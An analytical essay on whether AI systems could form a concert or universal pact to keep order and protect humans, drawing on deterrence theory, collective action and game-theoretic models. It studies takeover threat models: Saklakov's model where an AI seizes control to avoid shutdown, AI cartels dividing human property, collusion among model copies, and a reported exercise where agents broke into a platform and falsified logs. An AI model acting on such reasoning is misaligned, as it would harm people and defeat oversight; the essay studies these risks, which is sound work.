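States might also keep order without promising one another anything. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) argues that rivals can deter a state from seeking dominance through AI by threatening to sabotage its project. A state that rushed ahead might lose control of its AI and endanger everyone. If it kept control, it could use the AI to subdue its rivals. Either risk gives rivals a reason to stop the project, by covertly disrupting the training of a model or, at the extreme, by bombing data centres. A state that expects this response has little to gain from trying. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI states.

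This is a balance of power rather than a concert or a pact, so a country that cannot carry out sabotage has no claim on anyone's protection. The threat of sabotage also applies to preparations made before any attack, which brings back the security dilemma. From outside, a large data centre built for medical research may look much like one built for a bid for dominance.

Hendrycks and colleagues accept that maintaining the arrangement would take care. They recommend that states build data centres far from cities, let rivals see some of what happens inside the centres, and make clear in advance how they would escalate. These measures require rivals to communicate, so a stable version of the arrangement would need some of the practices of a concert.

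| Arrangement | Members | What they have promised | If a member breaks the rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| **US–China dialogue** | Two states | To exchange views and report incidents | No agreed response |
| **White House accord** | Six companies | To control and audit their own models | No formal enforcement |
| **UN panel and dialogue** | All UN member states | To study and discuss AI | No power to act |
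| **Threatened sabotage** | States able to carry it out | Nothing | Rivals may sabotage its project |

### Could AI systems keep a concert going?

If several leading AI systems began to act for themselves, they would start without most of what held the victors of 1815 together. Those governments had fought the same enemy for two decades and dreaded another war. AI systems learn about war from human writing, and nobody knows whether this would make them more careful.

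Powerful AI systems could still have a common enemy. It might be a system that tried to dominate the rest, as Napoleon's France had, or it might be humanity, if people kept the power to switch all of them off. Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, modelled a single AI system that earns a reward *r* at every step until humans shut it down. The system can remove the risk of shutdown by seizing control, at a one-off loss of *C*. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, staying obedient is worth about 50*r* and seizing control is worth 99*r* − *C*. Seizing control is therefore better for the system unless *C* is more than about 49*r*.

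Saklakov assumes that the system gives no weight to human welfare and that a seizure always succeeds, so the result is not a forecast. The model also has only one AI system, and Saklakov leaves open whether several would cooperate against humans or compete. But if each of them had this incentive, they would have a common enemy in the people their concert was supposed to protect, and uniting against those people would strengthen the concert.

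Jervis's theory also requires more than two powers, so that a betrayed member has another power to turn to. There are enough companies to meet this condition, since five of the accord's signatories build advanced models and China has its own developers, but there may not be enough countries. If the American government took control of American companies' systems in a crisis, five potential members would become one, leaving only the United States and China.

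A member must also be able to survive being betrayed once. Hendrycks and colleagues describe possible weapons that would make this difficult, such as an AI-enabled cyberweapon that could suddenly destroy a country's critical infrastructure. Unlike a state, an AI system can store copies of itself elsewhere. These would survive an attack on its data centre, but they could do nothing without chips to run on. Hendrycks and colleagues expect power to depend on both the capability of AI systems and the number of chips available to run them. An attacker that captured a rival's chips could therefore strip it of its power without deleting every copy.

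The powers of 1815 were also mostly content with what they had, but the United States and China are not. American officials restrict chip sales to protect their country's lead, while China objects to the restrictions and is developing its own chips. McGuire thinks China is close enough behind to believe it can catch up, which makes a fixed division harder to agree on. For AI systems acting for themselves, much would depend on their goals. A system that needed only a certain amount of computing power could accept a fair share, but one that could achieve more of its goals with every additional chip would never have a reason to be satisfied.

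AI systems might observe one another's conduct better than nineteenth-century governments could. Ministers can hide their intentions, whereas an AI system consists of files that others could inspect if they had access. Hammond and colleagues suggest research on mutual transparency, and on monitoring that protects private information, to build trust. But they also list deception, hidden messages and undetectable threats among the risks.

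Inspection depends on records that the inspected system cannot alter. VOA cites a Reuters report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a 2026 safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs. Large data centres are hard to conceal, so a build-up of chips would probably give years of warning, but it is much easier to hide what the chips are doing at a given moment. A cyberattack may be over before anyone notices it.

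### A lead that lasts seven weeks

The Concert also benefited because its members' rank changed slowly. The five powers that met in 1818 were still Europe's leading powers when Britain and France entered the Crimean War in 1854. The research organisation Epoch AI combines results from many tests of AI models into a single capabilities index. From February 2024 to June 2026, the lead on this index changed hands 17 times, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks.

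At that rate the lead changes about seven times a year. If a concert met every three months, the lead would change almost twice between meetings. If its founders had fixed a list of member models in February 2024, newer models would have long overtaken all of them by June 2026. The members would still have had a say in every decision, and perhaps a veto, while the most capable systems had no seat and no reason to respect the concert's rules.

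The founders could instead revise the list every few months, but this would weaken the members' reasons to cooperate. In the repeated game with ordinary payoffs, a power cooperates only if it expects at least an even chance of another round. A member that expected to lose its seat before the next meeting would risk little by cheating now. A list of developers would probably last longer than a list of models, since the same few companies can alternate in the lead. But the members would then be companies, and the concert would restrain AI systems only as well as those companies could.

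The leader on an index is also not necessarily the strongest power. The index summarises how well a model does on tests, not how many copies its owner can run or what those copies can control. Suppose one system scores slightly higher than another, but its owner has enough chips for 10,000 copies and the other's owner has enough for 100,000. The second system would be the greater power for most purposes. Its owner could also keep that advantage through several changes of leader, because a new data centre takes much longer than seven weeks to build.

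A brief lead could still be decisive if a system could quickly turn it into weapons or still more capable AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks, could speed up all later military innovation. So far each leader has soon lost its place, which suggests that no lead has yet been decisive.

Frequent changes in the lead may help a concert. A leading power that expects to be second in two months has a reason to support rules that protect whoever is second. But the same expectation might tempt it to use its advantage while it can. Which motive is stronger depends on how much damage a power could do in a few weeks, and Epoch's figures do not measure that.

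### Counting members that someone can copy

A universal pact has to define its members. This is usually easy for states, because there are fewer than 200 of them and new ones rarely appear. Hammond and colleagues observe that developers can easily duplicate AI systems, which lets them spread the cost of training one system over millions of copies. With so many copies, "all members" and "one member, one vote" have no settled meaning.

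In a vote among three AI systems from different developers, Alpha might have 600 running copies, Beta 300 and Gamma 100, with each copy using one chip. Alpha's copies might also come in four slightly different versions. The balance of votes would depend on whether they were allotted by system, version, copy or chip, and each method would leave room for manipulation.

| Voting rule | Alpha | Beta | Gamma | How to gain votes |
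|---|---|---|---|---|
| **One vote per running copy** | 600 | 300 | 100 | Start more copies |
| **One vote per version** | 4 | 1 | 1 | Retrain the system into more versions |
| **One vote per developer** | 1 | 1 | 1 | Split the company |
| **One vote per chip** | 600 | 300 | 100 | Obtain more chips |

Giving each copy a vote is the worst rule, because Alpha's developer could double its votes without buying more chips by running two copies on each chip at half the speed. Allocating votes by number of chips prevents this but gives most of the votes to whoever already has the most power, which brings the pact close to a concert. Allocating votes by developer gives them to companies rather than AI systems.

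States have had a mild form of this problem. In 1945 the Soviet Union obtained separate seats in the United Nations for Ukraine and Belarus, which were then part of its territory. But it had to negotiate for these two extra votes and could not quickly create hundreds more.

Copying also makes it unclear whom a pact protects and whom it should hold responsible. If a company switches off a thousand copies to save electricity, a pact that counts each copy as a member would have to treat this as an attack on a thousand members. If one copy breaks the rule, the other members must decide whether to punish that copy, every copy of the same model or the company that runs them. Deleting one copy may not deter further violations if the others share its goal and can continue its work. Punishing every copy may destroy some that kept the rule.

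### Members that fail together

A pact also relies on most of its members remaining loyal when one attacks. It is reasonable to assume Inis Claude's "lonely aggressor", a violator with few accomplices, when each government decides for itself. But AI systems built from the same model share most of what determines their behaviour. Hammond and colleagues list homogeneity and correlated failures among the risks of networks of AI agents. A flaw that leads one system to attack may be present in every other copy, including those that are supposed to stop it.

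Suppose each of five systems has a 1 per cent chance of turning on humans in a given year. If these risks are independent, the chance that all five turn in the same year is one in ten billion. If all five run the same model and respond to events in the same way, the chance is one in a hundred. Most real cases would fall in between, because further training and different tasks make systems built from one model behave less alike. Systems from separate companies may also share some weaknesses, because much of what they learn comes from human writing. Hammond and colleagues list undesirable dispositions acquired from human data among the risks.

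Copies of one model, faced with the same situation, might each decide separately to stop obeying. They would not need to conspire, so monitoring their messages would reveal no plot. An outsider could also disable every enforcer at once by exploiting a weakness they share.

Similarity can help keep peace among AI systems. Copies of one model may predict one another's behaviour well, which would leave them less uncertain about betrayal and so less afraid of it. But being able to cooperate more easily would also help them collude against humans. For enforcement, the number of separately developed models therefore matters more than the number of systems. Five systems built from two models may act as little more than two independent members, and if one of the five attacks, those that share its model are the least likely to stop it.

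## Whether a few leading systems or all of them could stop a violator

Even if most powerful AI systems wanted to protect humans, they would still have to be able to stop one that attacked. A concert would leave this to a few leading systems, while a universal pact would require every system to help.

The case for a concert rests on three claims. Members of a small group can see that their contributions matter, so they have less reason to free-ride. A small group also reaches agreement faster than a large one. And if a few systems hold most of the power, they can defeat a violator without help. If all three are true, a concert would act while the members of a universal pact were still waiting for one another.

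### Who has a reason to act

*Collective action* (Olson 2008) explains why people with a common interest often fail to act on it. Farmers who grow the same crop would all gain from a tariff on imports of it. But each farmer would get the higher price whether or not he paid dues to the organisation lobbying for the tariff, and his dues alone are very unlikely to determine whether it passes. A rational, self-interested farmer therefore doesn't pay them.

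Members of a small group have more reason to act for the group and to bargain with each other. If an industry consists of two equal firms, each gets half the benefit of anything it does for both, so it may gain by acting alone. Each firm also affects the other enough to make bargaining worthwhile. In a group of ten equal members, each gets a tenth of the benefit of its own effort, and in a group of a million, each gets a millionth. Nobody bargains in a group that large, because no other member would notice the effect of one member's refusal.

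Leading AI systems would be in the firms' position, and lesser ones in the farmers'. Suppose there are five leading systems and a hundred lesser ones, and one of the leaders attacks. Stopping it is worth 16 units of resources to each of the other leaders and 0.2 to each lesser system. If stopping it takes 12 units, any one of those leaders would gain 4 by supplying them all itself. The hundred lesser systems could also supply the 12 units by contributing 0.12 each, leaving each 0.08 better off. But a lesser system that contributed nothing would get the same protection if the rest contributed, and hardly anyone would notice the missing share.

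Leaders can free-ride too. A University of Warwick lecture handout models two countries that can provide a benefit *B* to each of them at a total cost *C*. If both help, each gets *B* − *C*/2. If only one helps, it gets *B* − *C* and the other gets *B*. The handout treats this as a Prisoner's Dilemma unless *B* is greater than *C*, in which case either country would rather provide the benefit alone than go without it.

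The leaders pass this test when stopping the violator requires a total contribution of 12, but not when it requires 40. At 40, all four could contribute 10 each and gain 6. But three of them could contribute 13.3 each and still gain 2.7, so each leader has a reason to hold back and let the other three contribute. If two hold back, the remaining two would have to contribute 20 each, which is more than the result is worth to them, so nobody stops the violator. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Free Rider Problem* describes the general pattern, in which a small subgroup may gain enough to provide for everyone but then faces a collective action problem of its own. An earlier edition points out that the subgroup can't punish free-riders by withdrawing its own contribution without harming itself.

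When members differ in size, the largest tend to pay most. In *An Economic Theory of Alliances*, Olson and Zeckhauser (1966) imagined an alliance between Big Atlantis and Little Atlantis. Big Atlantis buys as much defence as it wants for itself, which is more than Little Atlantis would have bought alone, so Little Atlantis buys none. The result is less extreme if countries become more reluctant to pay for defence as they spend more on it, but the larger ally still bears more than its share, which Olson calls the "exploitation of the great by the small".

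Olson and Zeckhauser's 1964 figures for NATO broadly fit the theory. The United States spent 9 per cent of its national product on defence and Luxembourg 1.7 per cent. But Portugal, which had the second-smallest economy in the alliance and was fighting wars in its African colonies, spent 7.7 per cent. PoliSciData's *Free-Riding in Alliances?* summarises a later study of 204 alliances formed between 1919 and 2007, which found little evidence that the economically smaller members free-ride. The lesser AI systems might therefore contribute more than Olson's argument predicts.

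Olson and Zeckhauser also allowed for an exception in all-out war, when a country may want so much defence that it doesn't cut its own effort as its allies do more. Britain kept up its war effort between 1941 and 1944 while American forces were growing rapidly. An attack that threatened all of humanity might have the same effect on the AI systems defending against it.

Olson's argument also assumes that members count only their own share of the benefit. A system that cared about people for their own sake would count every life saved, so adding members would not weaken its reason to act. If AI systems cared about people in this way, group size would matter less to them than to self-interested states. They would still need to coordinate, because each might expect another to do the work.

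Olson's remedy for large groups of self-interested members is the selective incentive, a reward or punishment that depends on whether a member has contributed. Trade unions have often made membership a condition of employment. A universal pact among AI systems could similarly deny chips or security warnings to members that did not help. But someone would have to control the chips and be willing to withhold them, probably the leading systems. Olson notes that established and well-placed groups usually have better access to such incentives. A universal pact might therefore depend on something like a concert to make its members contribute.

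### Whether a small group is faster

If one leader attacks, the other four form six pairs that might need to talk, while the 104 systems that remain in a universal pact form 5,356. Haass and Kupchan expected a similar advantage from their six-member global concert. Al Majalla reports that they thought it would be far nimbler than existing international bodies. World Politics Review's *A Concert of Powers Is an Idea Whose Time Has Come—and Gone* lists emergency responses to regional security crises among such a concert's purposes.

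But small groups can deadlock too. In *The New Concert of Powers* (2021), Haass and Kupchan complain that disputes among the Security Council's five veto-wielding members regularly paralyse it. Their proposed concert would have no veto because it would not take decisions. Its members would consult, build support for joint action and leave operations such as peacekeeping to others. They might agree within hours that someone should stop an attack, but then have to find someone willing to do it.

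The voting rule can matter more than the number of members. Suppose each system has a 90 per cent chance of agreeing that an attack has occurred and calls for a response. If the decision must be unanimous, four leaders will reach it about 66 per cent of the time, while 104 systems will almost never do so. If a simple majority is enough, the 104 systems are almost certain to reach it. A universal pact could also authorise any member to respond at once to a clear attack, with the others reviewing the decision afterwards. This would be faster than a concert whose members had to consult first, but a mistaken response would be more likely.

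AI systems might not need long to confer. Hammond and colleagues observe that if agents share the same preferences and can communicate, one can announce what it will do and the rest can follow, because none has a reason to lie. They expect coordination to remain difficult where communication requires too many resources or agents must decide in a split second. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggests that superhuman AI systems might cooperate more easily than people because they could exchange information quickly, examine one another's internal workings and perhaps reason better about when to cooperate.

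If so, a concert would lose much of its advantage in speed, and most of the time that remained would be spent establishing what had happened. Four systems with the same false evidence would be no better at this than a hundred, and possibly worse, since a larger group is more likely to include a member that saw something the others missed. But a larger group also gives a violator more chances to plant false reports. A small group is therefore faster mainly when its members already agree on the facts and only need to decide who will do what.

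### Whose power decides the outcome

The claim that a few systems could stop a violator on their own is easiest to test with numbers. In this illustrative example, five leading systems each hold 16 per cent of all power, and a hundred lesser systems share the remaining 20 per cent equally. Power means whatever decides a conflict between AI systems, such as chips, weapons and control of infrastructure, and the side with more of it wins. Each cell below gives the enforcers' power first and the violators' second.

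| What the leaders do | Leaders act alone | Half the lesser systems help | All the lesser systems help |
|---|---|---|---|
| **One violates** | 64 against 16 | 74 against 16 | 84 against 16 |
| **Two violate together** | 48 against 32 | 58 against 32 | 68 against 32 |
| **Three violate together** | 32 against 48 | 42 against 48 | 52 against 48 |
| **Four violate together** | 16 against 64 | 26 against 64 | 36 against 64 |
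| **One violates and the other four stay out** | 0 against 16 | 10 against 16 | 20 against 16 |

If one of the five leaders violates, the other four outweigh it four to one, and the lesser systems hardly matter. If two violate, the remaining three can still defeat them without help. If four violate, no coalition is strong enough to stop them. The lesser systems decide the outcome only when three leaders violate, or when one violates and no other leader will fight it. Universal membership therefore adds most when the concert has split or refuses to act.

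A concert can split even if most of its members mean well. They may disagree about who attacked first, or each may hesitate to fight an equal, as the great powers hesitated over Manchuria. Mearsheimer warns that a concert may collapse when its members have a dispute, because each then follows its own interest. He adds that a state may stay out of a war so that the others wear each other down, or join the aggressor for a share of the spoils. If an order among AI systems relied only on its leading systems, a split among them would leave it with no other way to stop a violator.

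But a fallback made up of lesser systems works only if more than four-fifths of them take part. To outweigh three violators, the two loyal leaders need at least 81 of the hundred lesser systems, because those systems must add more than 16 per cent of all power. If half stay out, the violators win by 48 per cent to 42. The lesser systems also need at least 81 members to defeat a single leader on their own.

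If each lesser system decides independently and has a 90 per cent chance of joining, the chance that at least 81 of the hundred will join is over 99 per cent. It falls to about 46 per cent if each has an 80 per cent chance, and to just under 1 per cent if each has a 70 per cent chance. A pact could therefore look dependable and then fail after a modest loss of confidence. A lesser system that changes sides also shifts the balance twice as much as one that stays out, because it weakens the defence and strengthens the attack. If ten of the hundred joined the three violators, each side would have 50.

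Having slightly more power than an attacker may not be enough either. If the enforcers need twice the violators' power, four leaders can still stop one, but three can stop two only with help from at least 80 lesser systems. If they need three times as much, even a universal pact cannot stop two leaders acting together. Four willing leaders can stop a single violating leader without the lesser systems unless they need more than four times its power.

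Shared models make a split more likely. Suppose three of the five leading systems are copies of one model, and each of the other two runs a different model. Each model has a 1 per cent chance of turning on humans in a given year, independently of the others, and copies always turn together.

| Chance in a given year | Five separate models | Three copies and two separate models |
|---|---|---|
| **At least one leader violates** | 4.9 per cent | 3.0 per cent |
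| **Three or more leaders violate** | About 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 100 |
| **Four or more leaders violate** | About 1 in 20 million | About 1 in 5,000 |

The copies make attacks rarer, because fewer separate models could go wrong. But they make a violation by three leaders about a thousand times as likely. The order would then go straight from no violators to three, without first facing one or two, which a concert can handle. The lesser systems could still stop the three, unless some of them were also copies of the faulty model. If ten were, and they joined the violators, the two sides would be equally strong.

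The example also counts a group's power as the sum of its members' power. Five leaders that train together may fight better than their total suggests, and a hundred lesser systems with different equipment and no common plan may fight worse. Members of a universal pact would need to agree on command and communication before an attack. But an attacker might find it harder to disable a hundred scattered systems than four large ones, unless the hundred all depended on the same few data centres.

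### When superior force comes too late

Even overwhelming force helps the victims only if it arrives before an attack has done its harm. Bengio and colleagues doubt that it would, arguing that attack could have such an advantage over defence that one superhuman AI system might do immense damage even if equally capable friendly systems existed.

Their example is a biological attack in which a system secretly prepares a highly contagious and lethal virus and releases it. Friendly AI systems might design a vaccine quickly, but people would still need months or years to test, manufacture and distribute it. Many could die in the meantime, and the attacker could release further viruses. The defenders might outweigh the attacker 84 to 16 and destroy it within an hour of the release, but the first virus would keep spreading, and an outbreak that doubles every week grows about a thousandfold in ten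 weeks.

This scenario does not measure how hard such an attack would be, and early detection and spare vaccine factories could reduce the damage. But it shows that a concert and a universal pact share the same limit. Both deter attacks by promising a response, and responding to the attacker does not undo the harm to its victims.

The promise may still prevent the attack. Suppose a system would gain *G* by attacking and lose *L* if the others punished it, and the chance that they would identify and punish it is *p*. Attacking is worthwhile only if *G* is greater than *pL*. In the biological example, the virus would leave the other AI systems unharmed, so they would keep all their power to punish. An attacker that valued its own survival and expected them to identify it would have good reason not to attack, even though nobody could save the people it infected.

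Deterrence weakens as the chance of identifying and punishing an attacker falls. If the other systems have only a one-in-four chance of doing so, the punishment must inflict a loss more than four times what the attacker hopes to gain in order to deter it. Hammond and colleagues warn that if AI improves cyberattacks faster than cyberdefence, coercion could become easier, more common and perhaps harder to detect.

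Deterrence also fails if the attacker has little to lose. Bengio and colleagues note that a system that knows its developers are about to replace it may act against humans even if it is unsure that its plan will work. It expects to stop existing anyway, so destroying it a little sooner is not much of a punishment. Making the enforcers stronger does not change that, whether there are four of them or a hundred.

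A threat to punish an attack can also stop being worth carrying out once the attack has succeeded. Protective systems would have good reason to stop the attacker from striking any survivors, but if nobody survived, fighting it would use up resources and protect no one. An attacker might foresee this and discount the threat, so the threat would be weakest against the worst possible attack. AI systems might solve this problem by making binding commitments to retaliate that others could verify. Hammond and colleagues think new kinds of credible commitment are possible, but note that many results so far are theoretical. A system bound to retaliate automatically might also do so after a false alarm.

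A violator could also attack the enforcers themselves. Bengio and colleagues argue that peace between two parties is stable if each knows that attacking could lead to its own destruction, as with two countries that have nuclear weapons, but not if one finds a reliable way to destroy the other first. In the power example, a leader that suddenly captured the chips of two rivals would hold 48 per cent of all power, the same as three leaders violating together, and only a nearly complete coalition could then stop it. If it captured a third rival's chips, it would hold 64 per cent and no coalition could stop it. The other leaders together had four times its power before the captures, but this would have helped only if they had acted then.

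The enforcers would have to prevent the harm from attacks like these instead of punishing the violator afterwards. They could inspect one another's systems, restrict access to dangerous materials and prepare defences such as vaccine production in advance. Bengio and colleagues say that detecting dangerous systems and preparing countermeasures need much more attention.

Prevention also makes universal coverage more important. A lesser system with 0.2 per cent of all power could not win a war against the leaders, but it might be able to release a virus. If each of the 105 systems had an independent 1 per cent chance of turning on humans in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be about 65 per cent, compared with about 5 per cent for the five leaders alone. Inspectors who watched only the leaders would miss most of this danger.

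A universal pact could make inspection a condition of membership. The leaders of a concert could also impose it on the lesser systems, since the leaders hold four times as much power. Under either model, the leaders would have to accept inspection too, and the rest could force a leader that refused only if they were willing to confront it before it had attacked anyone.

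## Whether leading AI systems would protect humans or divide them up

Four leading AI systems strong enough to stop a fifth could also agree with it on what each may take. In 1772 Russia, Austria and Prussia avoided a war over Turkish provinces by dividing Poland. A concert of AI systems might settle its disputes the same way, by dividing up land, energy and computer chips that belong to people. Whether it did would depend on what the systems wanted and what people could offer or threaten.

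### How a concert could become a cartel

Suppose two leading systems each claim 15 units of resources, but only 20 units are free. Each would lose 12 units in a war. They can compromise on 10 each, which leaves both 5 short. But if people hold another 40 units that they cannot defend, the systems can take 10 of those, giving each the 15 it claimed. The systems do better this way than under the compromise, unless people can respond to the seizure by inflicting combined losses of more than 10 units on them.

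Leading AI systems would divide humans up if the systems gain by avoiding conflict with each other, people hold things the systems want, and people cannot punish them. The systems would then lose least by settling their disputes with what people hold. Better diplomacy among the systems would not help people in this case and might hurt them, since rivals that could not trust each other to respect a division might never attempt one.

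Bengio and colleagues expect collusion of this kind wherever AI systems can reach their goals more easily by cooperating at people's expense. Nobody would have to program it, because it can follow from each system pursuing its own objective well. They are particularly concerned about copies of one system, and about a system and its improved successors, which may share the same goals. They also doubt that a bargain with humans would last, since a self-preserving AI agent would probably keep its side only until it could take over.

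Bengio and colleagues think AI systems resemble an invasive species more closely than a predator, because companies design them to do what people do. A predator starves if it hunts its prey to extinction, while an invasive species can thrive after it has displaced the natives.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares are AI researchers who expect superhuman AI to kill everyone if companies build it with current methods. In *Won’t AIs need the rule of law?*, part of the online supplement to their 2025 book, they describe two AI systems that agree to leave each other's things alone unless they negotiate a trade. The systems don't need to agree that most of the Earth's resources belong to humans if humans could not put up much of a fight. Yudkowsky and Soares also don't assume that there will be several systems to bargain. One might outpace the rest, or several might build a single successor to represent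 their combined goals. In either case, people would have no rivalry among AI systems to exploit.

The argument is more convincing about property and having a say than about survival. A business cartel overcharges its customers but wants them to stay in business. An AI cartel's interest in keeping people alive and productive would depend on what it could get from them.

### Why a robber might leave something behind

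Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, uses a series of simple games to study this problem. He grants the pessimists several assumptions, including that the superintelligence gives no weight to human welfare and wants something people own, such as zinc for making paperclips. If punishing theft would cost a government less than the harm the theft would do, the superintelligence buys its zinc. He then considers the case where it is too strong for any government to punish.

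In one of them, several equally strong systems each dominate an area, and people can move part of their production from one area to another. In each period the local system can trade, steal everything, or skim, which means taking little enough that people prefer to stay. If it steals everything, people start leaving and never come back. They don't try to punish it, because that would add to their losses and achieve nothing.

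Let *S* be what the system gets in the period when it steals everything, *T* what it gets in each period by skimming, and *s* what it still gets in each later period once its theft has driven people away. *T* no longer means the temptation payoff, as it did in the Prisoner's Dilemma above. As before, *d* is the discount factor.

Skimming for ever is worth *T*/(1 − *d*). Stealing is worth *S* now and *s* in every later period, or *S* + *ds*/(1 − *d*). Multiplying both by 1 − *d* and rearranging shows that skimming is at least as good when:

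*d*(*S* − *s*) ≥ *S* − *T*

The right side is the immediate gain from stealing. The left side is the present value of the future income the system loses by stealing. Honest trade is never the system's best option in this game, because Thompson assumes that it yields less than theft or skimming. The best outcome available to people is therefore a system that robs them only moderately.

Thompson gives no figures, so the ones here are hypothetical. If *S* is 100, *T* is 40 and *s* is 10, the immediate gain from stealing is 60. The system skims if *d* is at least (*S* − *T*)/(*S* − *s*), which is 60/90, or 0.67.

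If the rivals agree to turn refugees away, people who have lost everything will still produce less, but they can no longer take their work elsewhere. The local system then collects 30 a period from them instead of 10. Its later loss falls to 70, so *d* must be at least 60/70, or 0.86. The agreement makes total theft more attractive, even though the rivals threaten no one themselves.

| Situation | *S* | *T* | *s* | Lowest *d* at which the system holds back |
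|---|---|---|---|---|
| **People can flee to a rival** | 100 | 40 | 10 | 0.67 |
| **Rivals turn refugees away** | 100 | 40 | 30 | 0.86 |
| **Rivals turn refugees away, and the local system skims more** | 100 | 55 | 30 | 0.64 |
| **Human output is nearly worthless** | 100 | 1 | 0 | 0.99 |
| **Human output is worthless** | 100 | 0 | 0 | None below 1 |

Thompson treats collusion among the systems as one reason people might be unable to leave, and he is still fairly optimistic about that case. A ruler with no rivals in effect owns everything its subjects will ever produce, so it has what the economist Mancur Olson called an encompassing interest in keeping them productive, and it taxes them instead of ruining them. The third row of the table partly supports Thompson. Once people cannot leave, the local system can raise its take from 40 to 55 without losing anyone, and a system that already takes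 55 gains less by seizing the rest. People would be about as safe from total robbery as under competition, but poorer in every period.

The same reasoning suggests that a settled division of humanity might be safer for people than an unsettled one. In Thompson's bleakest game, many systems have uncertain claims to the same people, and each expects only one chance to take anything. None has a reason to leave something for later, because a rival may take it, whereas a system with a secure sphere of influence would have one.

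Even then, Thompson thinks, people would have some leverage, because the system cannot steal goods they have not yet produced. They could refuse to produce more than they need to live on unless the system paid them in advance. Let *E* be the value of the trade to the system, *I* the value of ignoring people and doing something else, and *b* the discount factor between payment and delivery. The system pays if *b* is at least *I*/*E*. With *E* at 20 and *I* at 10, *b* must be at least 0.5. But the threat works only if people refuse together, and if the system can neither force them to work nor do better by taking the mine. Thompson discusses enslavement separately, and argues that a patient owner would give its slaves food, healthcare and education if this raised their output. This would limit cruelty, but people would still have no property and no say.

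### Patience before and after a takeover

Thompson expects superintelligent systems to be patient, because they can keep backups and have no natural lifespan. A system might still be impatient if it expected a competitor or its own successor to replace it. A system with a 60 per cent chance of still holding its area in the next period cannot have a discount factor above 0.6, which is too low for restraint in every row of the table. This worry is plausible, because the median lead on Epoch AI's index has lasted about seven weeks.

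Some researchers have proposed training AI systems to care only about the short term, so that they have less reason to seek power or resist shutdown. Thompson warns that this may backfire, since a powerful system with no interest in the future would rob people as thoroughly as it could.

In Saklakov's model, by contrast, people can still switch the system off, and patience makes it more dangerous because a far-sighted system has more future rewards to protect by seizing control. With a 1 per cent chance of shutdown at each step, a system with a discount factor below about 0.91 would stay obedient even if it lost nothing by taking over. Above that level, it would seize control unless it stood to lose enough by doing so.

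The two results are compatible because Thompson's model assumes a system that has already escaped human control, while Saklakov's assumes one that has not. A very patient system might therefore take over and then govern moderately. A very impatient one might obey people as long as it had to, and plunder them if it ever found that it didn't. Training a system to be short-sighted thus relies on people never losing control of it. The models measure time and payoffs differently, so exact thresholds deserve little weight.

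### When people have little to sell

The last row of the table is the serious difficulty for Thompson's optimism. In that row, people still hold land, metals and energy worth 100, but they produce nothing worth having, so *T* and *s* are both zero. The condition becomes 100*d* ≥ 100, which no discount factor below 1 satisfies, so even the most patient system would take everything.

Thompson concludes that the worst outcome occurs only if people cannot punish the system, cannot leave, and face a system that does not care about the future. The last row adds a fourth way for people to lose, which is having nothing the system wants to buy or tax later. Thompson says a system that needs nothing from humans would have little reason to steal, and if its activities did harm as a side effect, people might pay it to do less of them. But a system may still want the land people live on even if it has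 no use for their work.

How soon human work would become worthless therefore matters. Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that people could keep trading with AI systems for much longer than many expect. They rely on comparative advantage, the principle that a party should buy something, even if it could make it better than the seller, when making it would mean giving up something worth more than the price. In their online summary of the paper, they imagine an AI system that is better than people at everything but wants above all to find prime numbers. Any chip it used for ordinary work would be unavailable for finding primes.

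Suppose that in an hour one chip can either find 1,000 primes or steer a robot that mends ten pipes. The system then finds 100 fewer primes for each pipe it mends. A person who mends one pipe an hour frees a tenth of a chip-hour, so the system gains by hiring that person at any hourly wage below the value of that chip time. So far the principle holds, however much better the system is at plumbing.

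But people also use food, space and power. If the resources that support this person could run three-tenths of a chip, the system would gain three times as much by taking them as the repair is worth to it. Comparative advantage shows that two parties do better by trading than by leaving each other alone, but not that the stronger one does better by trading than by robbing the other. More generally, according to the blog post *Might law save us from uncaring AI*, it seems at first glance that a creature that can take people's property will do so when the property, minus what the creature would lose by stealing it, is worth more than anything people might produce with it.

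Salib and Goldstein want the law to make trade between humans and AI systems possible before conflict breaks out. Under present law, an AI system is its developer's property. The developer has good reason to switch off or retrain a system whose goals differ from its own, and the system has good reason to resist. This is a Prisoner's Dilemma: each does best to disable the other permanently, whatever the other does. Threatening the system with punishment adds little, because it already expects people to switch it off. A promise not to switch it off is hard to believe because people could withdraw it later, and the promise helps the system only by making people worse off to the same degree.

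A peace treaty would not solve the problem either, because a side that had been destroyed could not sue the other for breaking it. Salib and Goldstein therefore propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies do. People and AI systems could then make billions of small bargains, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each bargain would benefit both sides, and the prospect of many more would give both a reason not to fight. An AI system that owned property would also have something a court could take away.

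This is a good argument about the period when human courts still work. Salib and Goldstein don't present the rights they propose as a complete solution, and they describe many ways catastrophe could still happen. If AI systems later wrote the law, they could keep contract and property rights for themselves and take them away from everyone else. Trade would give them no reason not to once people's land was worth more to them than people's work.

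### A law that AI systems need for themselves

In *Prefer Law to Values* (2009), the economist Robin Hanson compares living among vastly more capable machines to choosing a country to retire in. A retired person has few skills to offer and mainly needs neighbours who respect property. Hanson argues that people could live comfortably on their savings in an immensely rich world if the machines keep the peace among themselves with the same law they use with people. In *Let's Not Kill All The Lawyers*, he sees no more reason for such machines to exterminate humans than people now have to exterminate everyone over 100, provided the machines become powerful gradually and stay integrated in society.

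The important word in Hanson's argument is "same". AI systems that trade and invest will probably need some rule about who owns what, but that doesn't mean the rule has to cover people.

In *The case for AI property rights*, Guive gives a reason why leading AI systems might not seize human property. Alaska's wealth, excluding federal property, is roughly a trillion dollars. The other 49 states could amend the constitution to take it and would easily win a war over it. Guive thinks they don't mainly because nobody would trust property rights afterwards. When the Bolsheviks nationalised industry and requisitioned crops from 1918, production collapsed, and Lenin retreated within a few years. AI systems that seized human property would similarly have to wonder which of them was next and whether investing was still worthwhile.

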